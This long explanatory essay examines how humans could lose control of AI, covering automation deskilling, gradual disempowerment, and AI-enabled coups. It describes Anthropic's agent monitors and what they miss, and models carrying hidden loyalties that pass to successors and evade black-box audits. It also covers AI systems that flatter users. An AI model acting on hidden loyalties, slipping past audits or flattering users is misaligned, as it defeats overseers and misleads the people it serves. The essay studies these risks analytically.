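Anthropic relies mostly on automated monitors to check its AI agents. IT之家 reports that in August one monitor blocked about 0.002% of more than a billion agent actions before they took effect. Another flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks, and about 50 of the most urgent go to human reviewers. This efficiently finds the worst behaviour that the monitors can detect, but the reviewers can't learn from those 50 transcripts what the monitors missed.

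### What happens to the people who check

Engineers ran into the same problem decades ago in factories and cockpits, where they automated the routine work and left people to watch for trouble. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, asked who would notice if the alarm system stopped working properly. Even highly motivated people can't keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. Making them keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

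Taking over from the machine is harder still. An experienced operator corrects a process with a few well-timed actions, while a beginner overcorrects and sends it swinging around the target. These skills fade without use, so an expert who has spent years watching a screen may perform like a beginner. But operators usually have to take over when something unusual has gone wrong, which calls for more skill than normal. They also need to know what the process has been doing. In manually controlled plants, operators might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it, but in an emergency there is no time for that. Automatic control can also hide a growing fault by compensating for it until it is beyond control.

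Even a skilled and alert person may be unable to judge a computer's decisions. The computer can weigh more factors than a person and do it faster, so nobody can check in real time that it is following its rules correctly. At best, a person can judge whether the result seems acceptable. But if the company installed the computer because human judgement wasn't good enough, it is unclear whose judgement to accept when they disagree. Bainbridge called monitoring such a computer "an impossible task". This loss of oversight is an example of what the 2025 *International AI Safety Report* called passive loss of control.

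She suggested having the computer make decisions using methods and at a pace that the operator can follow, even if this is less efficient. An organisation that adopted AI for its speed may not want to give up that efficiency.

Some of these problems are less serious in an office, because a caseworker who doubts a decision can reopen the file next week, while a reactor operator may have only seconds to act. But the caseworker still needs to know what a sound decision looks like, which people learn mainly by making decisions and seeing how they turn out. Automation bias, the tendency to follow automated advice and discount evidence against it, can affect both caseworkers and operators.

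### How an organisation forgets

The loss of skill is hard to see at first because the people who supervise a new system used to do its work themselves. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her time, which former manual operators monitored, were "riding on their skills", and that later generations of operators would not have those skills.

An organisation can lose the knowledge of how to make something it once produced. In the 2000s, American nuclear weapons engineers needed more of a classified material, code-named Fogbank, that their predecessors had last made in the 1980s. The US Government Accountability Office reported in 2009 that the weapons agency had kept few records of the process, and that almost all the staff who knew it had retired or left. Relearning it took years and cost tens of millions of dollars. The original workers had never known that the process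 depended on an impurity in the ingredients. The engineers used purer ingredients that lacked it, so at first the new material came out wrong.

Fogbank did not involve AI, but an organisation that hands a job to AI could lose know-how in the same way if it stopped training people and never recorded what its experts knew. For now, companies have a good reason to keep their experts. In Anthropic's analysis of coding sessions, Claude did more work per instruction for people who knew more about the subject. But many of these people became experts by doing the kind of work that Claude now does. When Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers, some worried about losing the skills they need to check Claude's work.

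AI could also help preserve knowledge by documenting procedures, explaining old code and teaching new staff. This would make it easier to change suppliers. The explanations are less helpful if they come from the same system that people have begun to doubt.

### When switching off costs too much

Anthropic would already find it hard to give up AI assistance. The evaluation group METR estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because of AI (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the company states in its filing that it will lose to its rivals unless AI helps to build its own successors. Anthropic's chief executive has called for the whole industry to slow down, but Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that the company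 won't do so alone.

This dependence comes from competition more than from lost ability. Anthropic's longer-serving engineers wrote nearly all their code themselves until early 2025, and they could probably return to that slower way of working if rivals did the same. Returning will get harder as the codebase grows beyond what people can maintain and more of the staff have never worked without AI.

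People who can't switch a system off may still be able to steer it. The benefits agency may be unable to pay anyone without its AI, but officials can change the income limits, and an obedient system will apply the new ones. Officials would lose that power only if they understood the work so poorly that they could no longer choose sensible rules or notice bad results. They might then approve whatever the system recommended. They would still formally be in charge, but they would have lost the ability to set goals, which Chin and colleagues count as part of control.

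Anthropic's research figures are relevant because when AI leads the work, it may make more of the important choices, such as which direction research should take (Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*). People could then fail to understand how dangerous the resulting models are. A company can lose control in this way even if every model follows its instructions.

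### Dependence that people can undo

Most people rely on calculators without much risk because schools still teach arithmetic, anyone can check a suspicious answer on paper or with another calculator, and taking ten minutes over a sum does little harm. Dependence on a tool is reversible when people can restore another way of doing the work before being without the tool causes serious harm.

Restoring a skill can take years and still be worthwhile. The US Naval Academy dropped navigation by the stars when satellite navigation made it seem unnecessary, then started teaching it again in 2015 because officers worried about attacks on GPS. The Naval Academy had time to restore the skill because the satellites were still working. The knowledge was still available because the US Merchant Marine Academy had never stopped teaching it.

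The benefits agency would have much less time. If deciding a claim by hand takes half an hour, 10,000 claims a day require about 667 caseworkers. Suppose the agency has kept only 33 who can decide claims by hand, and training a new one takes a year. After a failure, those 33 could handle about 5% of the claims while everyone else waited for money to buy food. Hiring more people would eventually solve the problem, but far too late for many claimants.

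Instead of relying on manual work, though, the agency could go back to an older version of the software, or automatically repeat last month's payments while the 33 caseworkers dealt with new and urgent claims. Some recipients would get the wrong amount, but few would go hungry. Bainbridge likewise recommended automatic shutdown wherever stopping is simple and cheap. But an aircraft in flight can't stop, so someone or something has to keep it stable.

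Bainbridge also suggested letting operators control the process by hand briefly in each shift, or practise on a simulator if that was impossible. Simulators can't reproduce faults that nobody has thought of, so training has to cover general problem-solving as well as fixed procedures. The agency could keep its 33 caseworkers in practice by giving them 5% of claims to decide without AI. That would take 250 staff hours a day, and it would look most wasteful when the AI was working best. Bainbridge noted that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators rarely have to step in.

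### If everyone forgets at once

An organisation that has lost a skill can usually hire people who still have it, as Klarna did after cutting its customer-service staff too far. This stops working if every organisation delegates the same job to AI and nobody learns it any more. The computer scientist Stuart Russell calls this danger "enfeeblement" in *Human Compatible* (2019). Civilisation has survived until now because each generation taught the next, and Russell estimates that this has taken about a trillion person-years of learning. Once machines can do the work, it may seem pointless for any one person to spend years learning it. If everyone reasons this way, humanity loses the ability to run its own civilisation without anyone having chosen that outcome.

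Dan Hendrycks and Mantas Mazeika list enfeeblement as a catastrophic risk in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022), and compare it to the film *WALL-E*, in which machines look after humans who have forgotten how to look after themselves. In *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), written with Thomas Woodside, they add that workers may find it hard to return to an industry after AI has automated it, and that people would have little incentive to gain knowledge or skills. Organisations might keep handing over control anyway, to keep up with a faster world.

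Almost everyone already depends on skills they don't have. Few people can grow their own food or repair a power station, and this is safe enough because somebody else can. People also learn things that machines do better. Chess has thrived since a computer beat the world champion in 1997, though fewer people would probably learn sewage treatment as a hobby. For work that society can't do without, governments could pay some people to keep learning and practising, much as they pay for military reserves.

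This would be a modest expense compared with the danger, but it may not be enough if AI keeps redesigning the systems that people are supposed to take over. Engineers who have practised on today's power grid might be unable to run one that AI had rebuilt several times to work faster and more cheaply. To stay able to take over, people would also have to turn down improvements that would make a system impossible for humans to operate.

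## The case that institutions will stop needing people

People who keep their skills can still lose influence if nobody needs those skills any more. A railway has to listen to its drivers because they can stop the trains by striking. Once the trains drive themselves, the railway can ignore the former drivers, even if they still know the job well. In *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that this could happen to nearly everyone, across the economy, culture and the state, in a process they call gradual disempowerment. They first published the argument in January 2025 and later presented a version at ICML, a leading machine learning conference.

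### Two reasons why institutions serve people

The argument starts from the claim that large institutions mostly work in people's favour. The careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours acknowledges in its guide *Gradual disempowerment* that institutions also produce wars and pollution, but people have become more numerous, richer and longer-lived.

Kulveit and colleagues give two reasons why institutions tend to serve people's interests. One is that people steer them deliberately, mainly by voting and by choosing what to buy. The other is that institutions can't run without human work and thought, such as soldiers who will fight and tax clerks who will turn up. This gives people some influence even in a country without elections, because a ruler who lets them starve loses the workers who bring in the harvest.

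AI threatens the second of these supports directly, by doing the work better or more cheaply. The authors think the first would then weaken too. Shops care what customers want because customers have money, and most people get their money from wages. Elections matter partly because a government that ignored the result would face strikes, unpaid taxes and officials who refused its orders. As in the benefits agency example, a government that has automated its offices and is funded by taxes from automated companies has much less to fear. The argument depends heavily on this step. Countries that live on oil income instead of their citizens' work offer some evidence for it.

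AI could also worsen the flaws institutions already have. An institution's targets never match people's interests exactly, and human employees often limit the harm this causes. For example, a salesman may decline to sell a pensioner a loan she can't repay. An AI system that follows its instructions more closely would sell her the loan. Developers can train AI to refuse such sales, but a lender may prefer a system that doesn't.

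### Three chains of events

Suppose a regional bank starts using AI to assess loan applications. Loan officers still approve each decision, which takes two days. A rival stops requiring approval and lends within minutes, and the bank loses customers until it does the same. Both AI systems do what the banks want, which is to lend where returns are highest. Highly automated companies offer the best returns, so the AI approves a loan for a robotic warehouse and rejects one for a family restaurant, though nobody at the bank decided to stop financing businesses that employ people. The restaurant closes, and its cooks look for work in a town that has fewer employers every year. They have less to spend, so the shops that serve them start to look like bad risks too. Meanwhile, the bank's savers earn more interest.

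In culture, the argument is that ideas have always needed people to spread them, so an idea that ruined its believers tended to disappear with them. AI can produce and spread ideas by itself, which removes this check. For example, a video service might replace its writers with AI and test thousands of versions of each drama to find the one people watch longest. If stories about lonely people who find happiness with an AI companion do well, the service will make more of them. Some viewers may then try such companions and spend less time with friends or in the clubs, churches and unions where they used to hear other opinions and organise. After 20 years, many of them might think it irresponsible to let a clumsy human overrule a machine, although no AI system set out to persuade them of this.

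Imagine a country whose government gets most of its revenue from a few automated companies. It can afford either to repair schools or to build a power line to new data centres. AI advisers correctly report that the power line will bring in more tax, so ministers build it, and a year later they make the same choice for the same reason. The teachers go on strike. In the past, a long strike would have cost the treasury a lot of money by keeping parents home from work, but now it costs almost nothing. AI also drafts the tax laws, which become so complicated that members of parliament need AI to explain what they are voting on. Elections still take place on time, but the winners can change very little without losing the revenue the government depends on.

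The paper predicts that the damage from any one of these chains will spread to the other two parts of society. If those parts stayed healthy, they might stop the chain. For example, voters could tax the warehouse and use the money to support the restaurant. But the paper predicts that automated companies would use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion, and both would then favour more automation. It compares this to the tobacco industry's influence on politics and culture, according to EconoTimes' *Researchers Warn AI Delegation Could Erode Human Influence* (2026). *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) adds that governments might not step in because they keep turning to visible emergencies, such as an industry about to collapse, and a slow loss of influence never becomes urgent.

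*Memetic Capture* (2026) argues that the spiral begins in culture, because that is where people form the values they bring to politics and business. As evidence, it claims that social media algorithms have already radicalised politics and shifted elections. The experimental evidence for this is weaker. In a study published in 2023, Andrew Guess and colleagues gave consenting Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed for three months around the 2020 US election and found no significant change in their political attitudes. But an experiment on individual users can't rule out slower effects on a whole society.

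### Richer, but with less say

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In the relative form, people's share of wealth and influence shrinks, though they may live better than before. In the absolute form, they can no longer get what they need.

Suppose an economy has an income of 100. Households receive 60, and AI-run companies keep 40 to spend on their own growth. If the economy then grows to 1,000 and households receive 120, their income has doubled but their share has fallen from 60% to 12%, so they have much less say in what the economy produces. This is relative disempowerment. It becomes absolute if the companies use their 880 to outbid households for land, water and electricity, until 120 buys less food and housing than 60 used to.

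"Gradual Disempowerment" bases its warning about extinction on the absolute form of disempowerment, because keeping billions of people alive and well takes a lot of land and energy. David Duvenaud, a co-author, told 80,000 Hours that keeping a "legacy human" around might come to look like an irresponsible use of resources that could support millions of virtual beings.

A relative decline in influence is not obviously bad. In a comment on Kulveit's 2025 post *Gradual Disempowerment*, Matthew Barnett pointed out that the aristocracy lost influence because of the industrial revolution, and that people generally don't consider this bad. But that influence went to other people, who used it to improve their own lives. It is much less clear that anyone would benefit if influence passed to automated companies and ministries.

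### Why obedient AI may not be enough

Every AI system in the three examples did what its operator wanted. The paper's lay summary therefore concludes that aligning individual systems with their designers' intentions is not enough.

One reason is competition. If the bank's manager saw that the town was emptying and asked the AI system for advice, it might truthfully answer that lending to the restaurant would help the town but that the bank would lose business to its rival. The advice would be excellent, but the bank couldn't afford to follow it unless its rival did too.

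The other reason is that the operator is usually an institution. The bank's AI serves the bank, and a manager who told it to put the town first would soon be fired. Critics reply that obedient AI would also help people see such traps coming and negotiate a way out together. This is the main disagreement between the two sides.

### How strong competition has to be

A simple model shows how much the argument depends on the size of the competitive advantage. Suppose that firms in which a person signs off every important decision produce 90% of an economy's output, and firms without sign-off produce 10%. Each year, the output of the firms without sign-off grows faster by a factor of 1 + g. After t years, the share of the firms with sign-off is

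9 / (9 + (1 + g)^t)

The shares are equal when (1 + g)^t = 9, so t = ln 9 / ln(1 + g). That takes about 45 years if g is 5% and about 12 years if g is 20%.

| Years | Share with human sign-off, 5% gap | Share with human sign-off, 20% gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 90% |
| 10 | 85% | 59% |
| 20 | 77% | 19% |
| 30 | 68% | 4% |
| 45 | 50% | 0.2% |

The smaller gap leaves time for several generations of politicians to respond, but with the larger one, firms that keep human sign-off are a small minority within 20 years. Their output need not shrink, though. If it grows by 2% a year, it is about 2.4 times as large after 45 years.

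The model leaves out a lot. A law could require human sign-off at every firm in a country, which would remove the advantage of skipping it there but not abroad. The law might also achieve little if one tired employee approved 500 decisions a day. Customers could insist on human approval too, and if a third of spending went only to firms that offered it, those firms' share of spending couldn't fall below a third.

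The advantage may also shrink, since firms run out of delays to remove and physical work such as building a factory still takes time. If a 5% advantage halves every ten years, the firms without sign-off never produce more than about 19% of output. If a 20% advantage shrinks at the same rate, they still match the other firms' output in a little over 20 years. Accidents can also cancel the advantage. A firm that grows 5% faster but has a 5% chance each year of destroying itself, as Knight Capital nearly did in 2012, gains nothing on average.

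But firms don't have to wait for a rival to outgrow them, because they can imitate it and drop human sign-off themselves. In 80,000 Hours' version of the argument, the first firms and politicians to rely on AI benefit from it, which encourages their competitors to follow.

The model also leaves out ownership. People could own every share in a company whose decisions they never see, and the profits would still be theirs.

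### What happens to the shareholders?

Tom Davidson, who studies AI and the concentration of power, raised this problem in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. If AI does all the work and earns no wages, all income goes to the human owners of capital, who can have AI invest it for them. Davidson found no concrete account in *Gradual Disempowerment* of how these people would lose their power. Only a few dozen people control the leading AI companies and the dominant governments, and truthful AI advisers would warn them if they were heading for disaster. It is hard to see why so few people would keep competing until none of them had anything left. Davidson expects power to end up with a small elite, which would be bad for everyone else but would not disempower humanity as a whole.

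Kulveit answered that people can keep legal ownership of assets and still lose wealth and control. An index fund may miss the most valuable new companies when the economy changes quickly. If an investor's fund grows 5% a year more slowly than the economy, the investor's share of the total halves about every 14 years. Shareholders also depend on the state to enforce their property rights, so they are safe only while the state continues to serve them. And someone may collect income in your name without giving you any say over it. For example, Britain's tax authority is called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, but the king no longer decides how to spend the customs money, as he did centuries ago.

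Kulveit thinks people at the top are often closer to servants of their institutions than masters. If the US government's AI is loyal to the government as an institution, officials may end up approving whatever it recommends. If it is loyal to the president personally, the president becomes something like a dictator, which the rest of the state and the citizens would resist.

The royal example is weaker than it looks. Another participant in the same discussion objected that English kings did not lose their power quietly, since Charles I was executed and James II was deposed. Parliament wanted the power it took from them. Davidson also asked why officials wouldn't notice that the government's AI was sidelining them and change its instructions. Kulveit's reply identifies several ways owners could lose control, but it doesn't combine them into an explanation of who would end up with the shareholders'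 money and why the shareholders would allow it.

Davidson tried to write that story himself and found it easier to believe when the AI had somewhat misaligned goals. In a version without misaligned goals, companies know how to make truthful AI but don't sell it, because customers prefer flattery and truthful models would embarrass the company. Executives come to believe their own marketing and use the same models, so nobody warns them. People come to admire those who hand everything over to AI. The few investors who want the truth keep their wealth, but they own less than 1% of the world and lose every vote. Davidson found this version more convincing than he expected, but still didn't consider it a major threat. AI has to be accurate wherever people can check its work, which may make it truthful elsewhere, and the companies' own employees would have strong reasons to want honest models.

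### From scenario to measurement

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh had already described another gradual route to catastrophe in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, which circulated in 2024 and appeared in a journal in 2025. Kasirzadeh contrasts "decisive" risks, such as a sudden takeover by AI, with "accumulative" ones. In an accumulative catastrophe, many smaller harms, including manipulation, cyberattacks, surveillance and economic disruption, weaken society until it can't survive a shock it would once have withstood. For example, a country can manage a week-long power cut if people trust official instructions and have savings, but the same power cut could bring it down once AI-generated fakes have destroyed that trust and half the population has lost its income. Gradual disempowerment doesn't require a final shock, because power stations and ministries may keep working smoothly while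 they serve people less and less.

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) tries to make these ideas more precise with a flow chart in which AI with general capabilities displaces human workers, who then can't afford basic necessities. Because such AI looks beneficial when it arrives, most of the protection has to come later, from how society adopts it and supports people who lose their jobs.

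*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) scores human agency from 0 (no meaningful influence) to 1 (strong influence). Permanent disempowerment requires both a low score and the loss of every realistic means of regaining influence. The score doesn't measure how influence is distributed among people, so a dictatorship and a democracy could get the same score. It also depends on someone's judgment about which kinds of influence count.

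Neither model tests whether disempowerment will happen. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual disempowerment scenarios, points out that they all assume uninterrupted progress in AI.

Douglas and Duvenaud, who had worked on the gradual disempowerment paper, also contributed to a narrower study, *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026). It used an automated tool to check 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that a user might come away with false beliefs, adopt value judgements that weren't really their own, or act against their own values. Some users, for instance, asked Claude to write romantic messages for them and apparently sent them unchanged. Severe cases of the most common problem, distorted beliefs, occurred in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, moderate and severe cases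 became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, for reasons the researchers couldn't establish. Users rated these conversations more favourably than average, so training an AI to please users may make the problem worse.

The low rates are weak evidence against gradual disempowerment, which concerns institutions more than conversations. A person could get perfect advice from a chatbot and still lose all bargaining power at work. Sharma and colleagues suggest that conversations could affect institutions, because before AI replaces people outright, teams of people and AI will outcompete people working without AI. If those teams' work reflects human values less well, more of the economy and culture will too.

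Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking the larger process through AI's share of economic output, its part in major corporate decisions, the cultural content it produces and its use in making policy and law. They haven't settled what level should trigger action, and EconoTimes notes that they give no probability or timetable. EconoTimes also describes an April 2026 MIT report on more than 20 companies, where workers spent more time supervising automated systems and less operating processes by hand, with no consistent change in the skills they needed. That could be an early stage of disempowerment or an ordinary change in their jobs.

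According to the paper's lay summary, nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to stop the process. David Krueger (2026), who co-wrote the paper, now runs Evitable, a nonprofit that aims to help society confront the risks of AI. In October 2026, CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* reported that researchers want preparations to begin now, and quoted one who called gradual disempowerment "a civilization-scale problem". *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) recommends taxing AI use, measured in tokens (the small pieces of text that models process), before governments lose their reason to care about citizens who no longer work. The money could replace some lost wages, but a government that relied on it would depend more on AI companies and less on its citizens' work.

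## The case that a few people will control the AI and everyone else will lose control

Tom Davidson doubts that humanity as a whole will gradually lose its power, but he thinks most people could lose theirs to a small group. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), which he wrote with Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar for the research organisation Forethought, argues that advanced AI could let a few people, or even one, seize control of a country. This could happen in an established democracy, even with AI that follows its instructions perfectly.

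### The power to refuse

On the night of 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent soldiers to the parliament. Many of the soldiers moved slowly and avoided using force. Members of parliament got inside, some by climbing the fence, and within three hours they had voted to end martial law. When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office the following April, it partly credited the vote to soldiers and police who had carried out their orders half-heartedly.

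Forethought argues that even dictators need soldiers, officials and workers, and that this spreads power through society because these people can refuse to cooperate. If machines that obeyed only the president had surrounded the parliament, the vote might never have taken place.

Suppose an illegal order needs the help of 100 people, and each has a 2% chance of refusing or calling a newspaper. If they decide independently, the chance that all of them go along is 0.98^100, or about 13%. If AI does most of the work and only five people need to know, the chance that all five go along is about 90%. These numbers are only an illustration, since real people influence one another and a ruler can replace a few who refuse. Human refusal is also an unreliable check, since soldiers and officials have carried out many terrible orders.

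AI could also refuse illegal orders, because developers can train it to. Copies of a model behave alike, so a well-trained army of machines might refuse more reliably than a human one. Automation therefore doesn't have to remove this check, but whoever sets the rules for training the AI would decide which orders it refuses.

### Loyalty, secrecy and exclusive access

Forethought identifies three factors that would make a coup easier. All three require AI far more capable than it was in April 2025, able to outperform the best human experts at tasks such as political strategy, weapons design and hacking.

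One way a few people could gain control is through AI that is openly loyal to an institution's leaders. This can happen without anyone planning a coup. For example, an army might rush to buy combat robots because war seems close. The president, as commander-in-chief, wants them to obey presidential orders. The developers train them to follow both the law and the president, but nobody settles which comes first if the two conflict. Even careful developers would find this hard to settle, because in a constitutional crisis the authorities may disagree about what the law says.

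An AI could also have a hidden loyalty, appearing to serve the institution that uses it while serving someone else, most likely an executive at the company that built it. If AI did most of that company's research, the executive could have each generation of models pass the loyalty on to the next, until governments and armies were using models that had it. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) reports tests in which outside audits mostly missed hidden loyalties, but checks of the training data caught them reliably.

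A model with a hidden loyalty has misaligned goals from the army's point of view, because it works against what its operator intends. It is obedient only if the executive counts as the operator. The other two risk factors don't have this complication.

The last factor is exclusive access, where a few people can use AI much stronger than anyone else's. Companies already use new models internally for months before releasing them. If AI speeds up research, a lead of a few months could become a very large advantage in capability. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) explains how this could happen even if the leader and its rival follow the same path. If one company is a year ahead and the power of AI doubles every year, its AI is always twice as powerful as its rival's. But if growth accelerates, so that power rises from 1 to 2, then 8, then 64 over three years, the leader's advantage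 grows from two times to four and then eight, although it is still a year ahead.

Access to the best models could also narrow within a company. Hundreds of researchers need to use them today, but if AI replaced those researchers, only a few executives might still have access. A government that merged the leading projects into one for security reasons could give its senior officials similar exclusive access.

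The forum post *Mythos and AI enabled coups* discusses exclusive access in connection with Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model that finds and exploits software vulnerabilities by itself. The worry is that someone with a much better hacking tool than everyone else could take over a country's autonomous weapons. This would also require an army that relies heavily on such weapons, and no army has yet replaced most of its soldiers with them.

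### Sudden coups and slow concentration

According to Forethought, more than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, but almost none in mature democracies, where soldiers are loyal to the constitution and expect other soldiers to be too. Automated forces might remove that protection. A leader could gain control of them through a badly designed chain of command, a loyalty secretly built into them, or hacking. Someone with exclusive access to advanced AI might also build a new force in secret.

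Elected leaders can also dismantle the limits on their power one at a time. In episode 46 of the podcast *AXRP*, Davidson gave the example of Venezuela, which was a fairly healthy democracy for decades but was widely considered authoritarian by 2020. It is hard to say when it stopped being a democracy. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026) cites research showing that democracies now erode this way more often than through classic coups.

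AI could help such a leader even if they broke no laws. Governments have many powers that they seldom use because they lack the staff. For example, a tax office might have only enough inspectors to examine 1% of businesses a year. With AI, it could check every tax return filed by the opposition's donors for small mistakes and fine the donors for each one. The fines would be lawful, but they would make it expensive to support the opposition.

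Power can also become concentrated without anyone trying to seize it. As Hadshar points out in *Extreme power concentration*, the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon needs about 1.5 million. Anyone who wants to do something that large has to persuade many people that it is acceptable, or at least worth the wages, but a company that could do it with AI would need to persuade far fewer.

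Hadshar told the podcast host Zershaaneh Qureshi in December 2025 that gradual changes like these could be as dangerous as a deliberate power grab. They are harder to notice because no single event, such as a president sending soldiers to parliament, makes them obvious to everyone. But they leave more time to respond. In 2023, for example, Polish voters removed a government that had spent eight years extending its influence over the courts and public television.

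### Who decides at an AI company

A few companies already dominate each stage of making advanced AI. Stead and Hobbs report in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control more than two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity. Nvidia had 83% of the market for AI chips in the first quarter of 2026, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced semiconductors. In April 2025, Forethought noted that only Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had ever led the rankings on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions. At the end of 2026, the strongest public models still come from those three companies.

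AI production is highly concentrated, but no company controls every stage. Anthropic and OpenAI need other companies' chips and data centres, so an executive trying to seize power would depend on suppliers who could refuse. That protection is weaker against a government, which might be able to give orders to several of the companies at once.

Formal power within a company can rest with even fewer people. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed in October before selling shares to the public, describes an unusually complicated division of votes. The table adds details from Lichtenberg (2026), *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, and 凤凰网 (2026), *Anthropic上市在即*.

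| Who | What they can decide |
|---|---|
| Long-Term Benefit Trust (five seats, one of them empty in October) | Elects and removes four of the seven directors |
| The seven co-founders, through one special share | Cast 50.1% of the votes on almost everything else, including the other three directors |
| Holders of ordinary shares | Cast the other 49.9% |
| Employees | Vote on a few matters, such as certain directors chosen by the trust if a board committee objects |
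| Partners such as Amazon and Google | Have no vote on their special class of shares, except where the law requires one |

At most a dozen people, the trustees and the founders, therefore hold most of the formal power. Ordinary shareholders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a vote. But if the founders can't agree, the special share follows the split in the ordinary votes, which then decide the outcome. The founders have pledged to give away 80% of their stake and can do so without losing control. They lose the special share's votes if, for 90 days, fewer than three of them remain in the company that holds it. The trustees choose new trustees themselves.

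The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported in August that Anthropic's leaders had never had extra votes before. But such arrangements are common, and Lichtenberg notes that 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of shares. Anthropic's structure also divides power between two groups, one of which, the trust, is supposed to have no financial interest in the company. This structure could protect safety work from investors who want quick profits. The concentration of votes would matter much more if the company's AI did a large part of society's work.

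Votes also don't fully determine who has power. In November 2023, OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, as it was legally entitled to do. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and Altman was back within five days. The board had the votes, but the company would have been worth little without its staff. Employees could also use this power to stop a chief executive. Their threat to leave would be much weaker at a company where AI did most of the research. Claude still leads only a minority of Anthropic's research, so the company's staff keep a lot of this power, though less than they had in early 2026.

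### Is rule by a few a loss of human control?

If a president commands an army of obedient machines, a human still controls the AI, so the *International AI Safety Report* would not count this as a loss of control. One could call it tyranny or misuse of AI, and respond with existing remedies against powerful rulers and companies, such as constitutions, independent courts and competition law.

Distinguishing the two problems matters in practice because a remedy for one can worsen the other. Engineers can make a runaway AI system safer by giving it a reliable off switch and making it more obedient. But a tyrant's AI already obeys the tyrant, who also holds the off switch, so better control of the AI would only make the tyrant more secure.

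A broad definition could also include too much. Hadshar writes that almost six billion people live in countries without free and fair elections. If rule by a few people counts as a loss of human control, much of humanity lost control long ago, and AI was not the cause.

Chin and colleagues argue that it matters which humans have lost control. If police drones ignore or threaten a citizen, that citizen has no more influence over them when they obey a general than when they obey nobody. Bales also observes that a cruel dictator losing control of society is different from people losing democratic control. Most people therefore do not value human control merely because some human is in charge.

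However, people can still overthrow existing dictatorships. Dictators need workers and powerful supporters, face foreign rivals, and eventually die. Stead and Hobbs list ways that AI could remove each of these limits: loyal AI could replace the workers and supporters, a lasting lead in technology could keep rivals weak, and AI could keep enforcing a ruler's values after the ruler's death. Stead and Hobbs call a concentration of power "extreme" only if it severely disempowers most people and nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it. The forum post *Extreme power concentration a map and research directions* argues that states with such concentrated power could be more stable and totalitarian than any in history, even if researchers had solved alignment.

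A dictator could order the AI to preserve the regime's laws forever and accept no further changes. After the dictator died, nobody could redirect the AI, even though it had never disobeyed an order. Humans would then have lost control of it even under the narrow definition.

It therefore makes sense to say that most people have lost control when a few others command the AI and the rest have no realistic way to regain influence. "Tyranny" or "misuse" better describes cases that ordinary political remedies can still reverse. But people may not know whether they can reverse a new regime until they have tried.

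### Could a small group really succeed?

In *Seizing Power* (2014), the political scientist Naunihal Singh argues that the success of a military coup depends mainly on what soldiers expect one another to do. Few of them want to fight their own side, so they tend to join whoever seems likely to win. This is why plotters seize radio stations and announce that they already have the army's support. If nobody contradicts them, a small part of the army can defeat a majority that would have preferred the old government.

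Coup plotters wouldn't need to persuade machines that were already loyal to them. Davidson told AXRP that a coup could succeed with only 10% of an automated army loyal to the plotters if the other 90% did nothing during a constitutional crisis. Designing military AI to stop and wait when the law is unclear could therefore help a coup succeed, even though it may seem like the safest design.

Plotters also need people to cooperate after they take power. Davidson mentioned a military regime in Ghana that handed power back because so much of society was unhappy with its rule. He thinks sufficiently advanced AI could replace the people who refused to cooperate. That would require automating far more than the army, because a regime whose AI ran the ministries would still depend on any people who drove lorries and repaired power lines. Strikes could remain effective for years after most office work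 had been automated, unless robots improved just as quickly.

*Compute-Sovereignty Capture* points out that AI can strengthen a state while making its ruler more dependent on the people who supply the AI. The engineers who maintain a robot army could be both useful and dangerous to a ruler, as generals have long been. Dividing control among several providers makes a coup harder, but only if no single group can block every way of regaining control. For example, a parliament, a court and the military might each have an emergency system for shutting down the robots. If all three systems ran in the same company's data centres, that company could disable all three.

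Davidson argues that other people's AI might not stop the plotters, because having equally good AI doesn't give everyone equal authority. An opposition party might get excellent advice from its own AI, but it couldn't install that AI in the army's robots or give the robots orders. A president can also demand loyal AI openly and claim that the law allows it. If only the plotters have access to the best AI, their opponents would have weaker AI as well as less authority.

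Company executives would find a coup harder in some respects. They would have early access to their own best models, but they would need to hide the AI's loyalty from their employees, their customers and the army. Someone might discover it years later by running a new test on an old copy of the model. An automated army would also contain hundreds of different systems, and Davidson acknowledges that it might be too difficult for one company to secretly build its control into all of them. He is more worried about presidents, especially in countries such as China and Russia, whose leaders already face few limits on their power.

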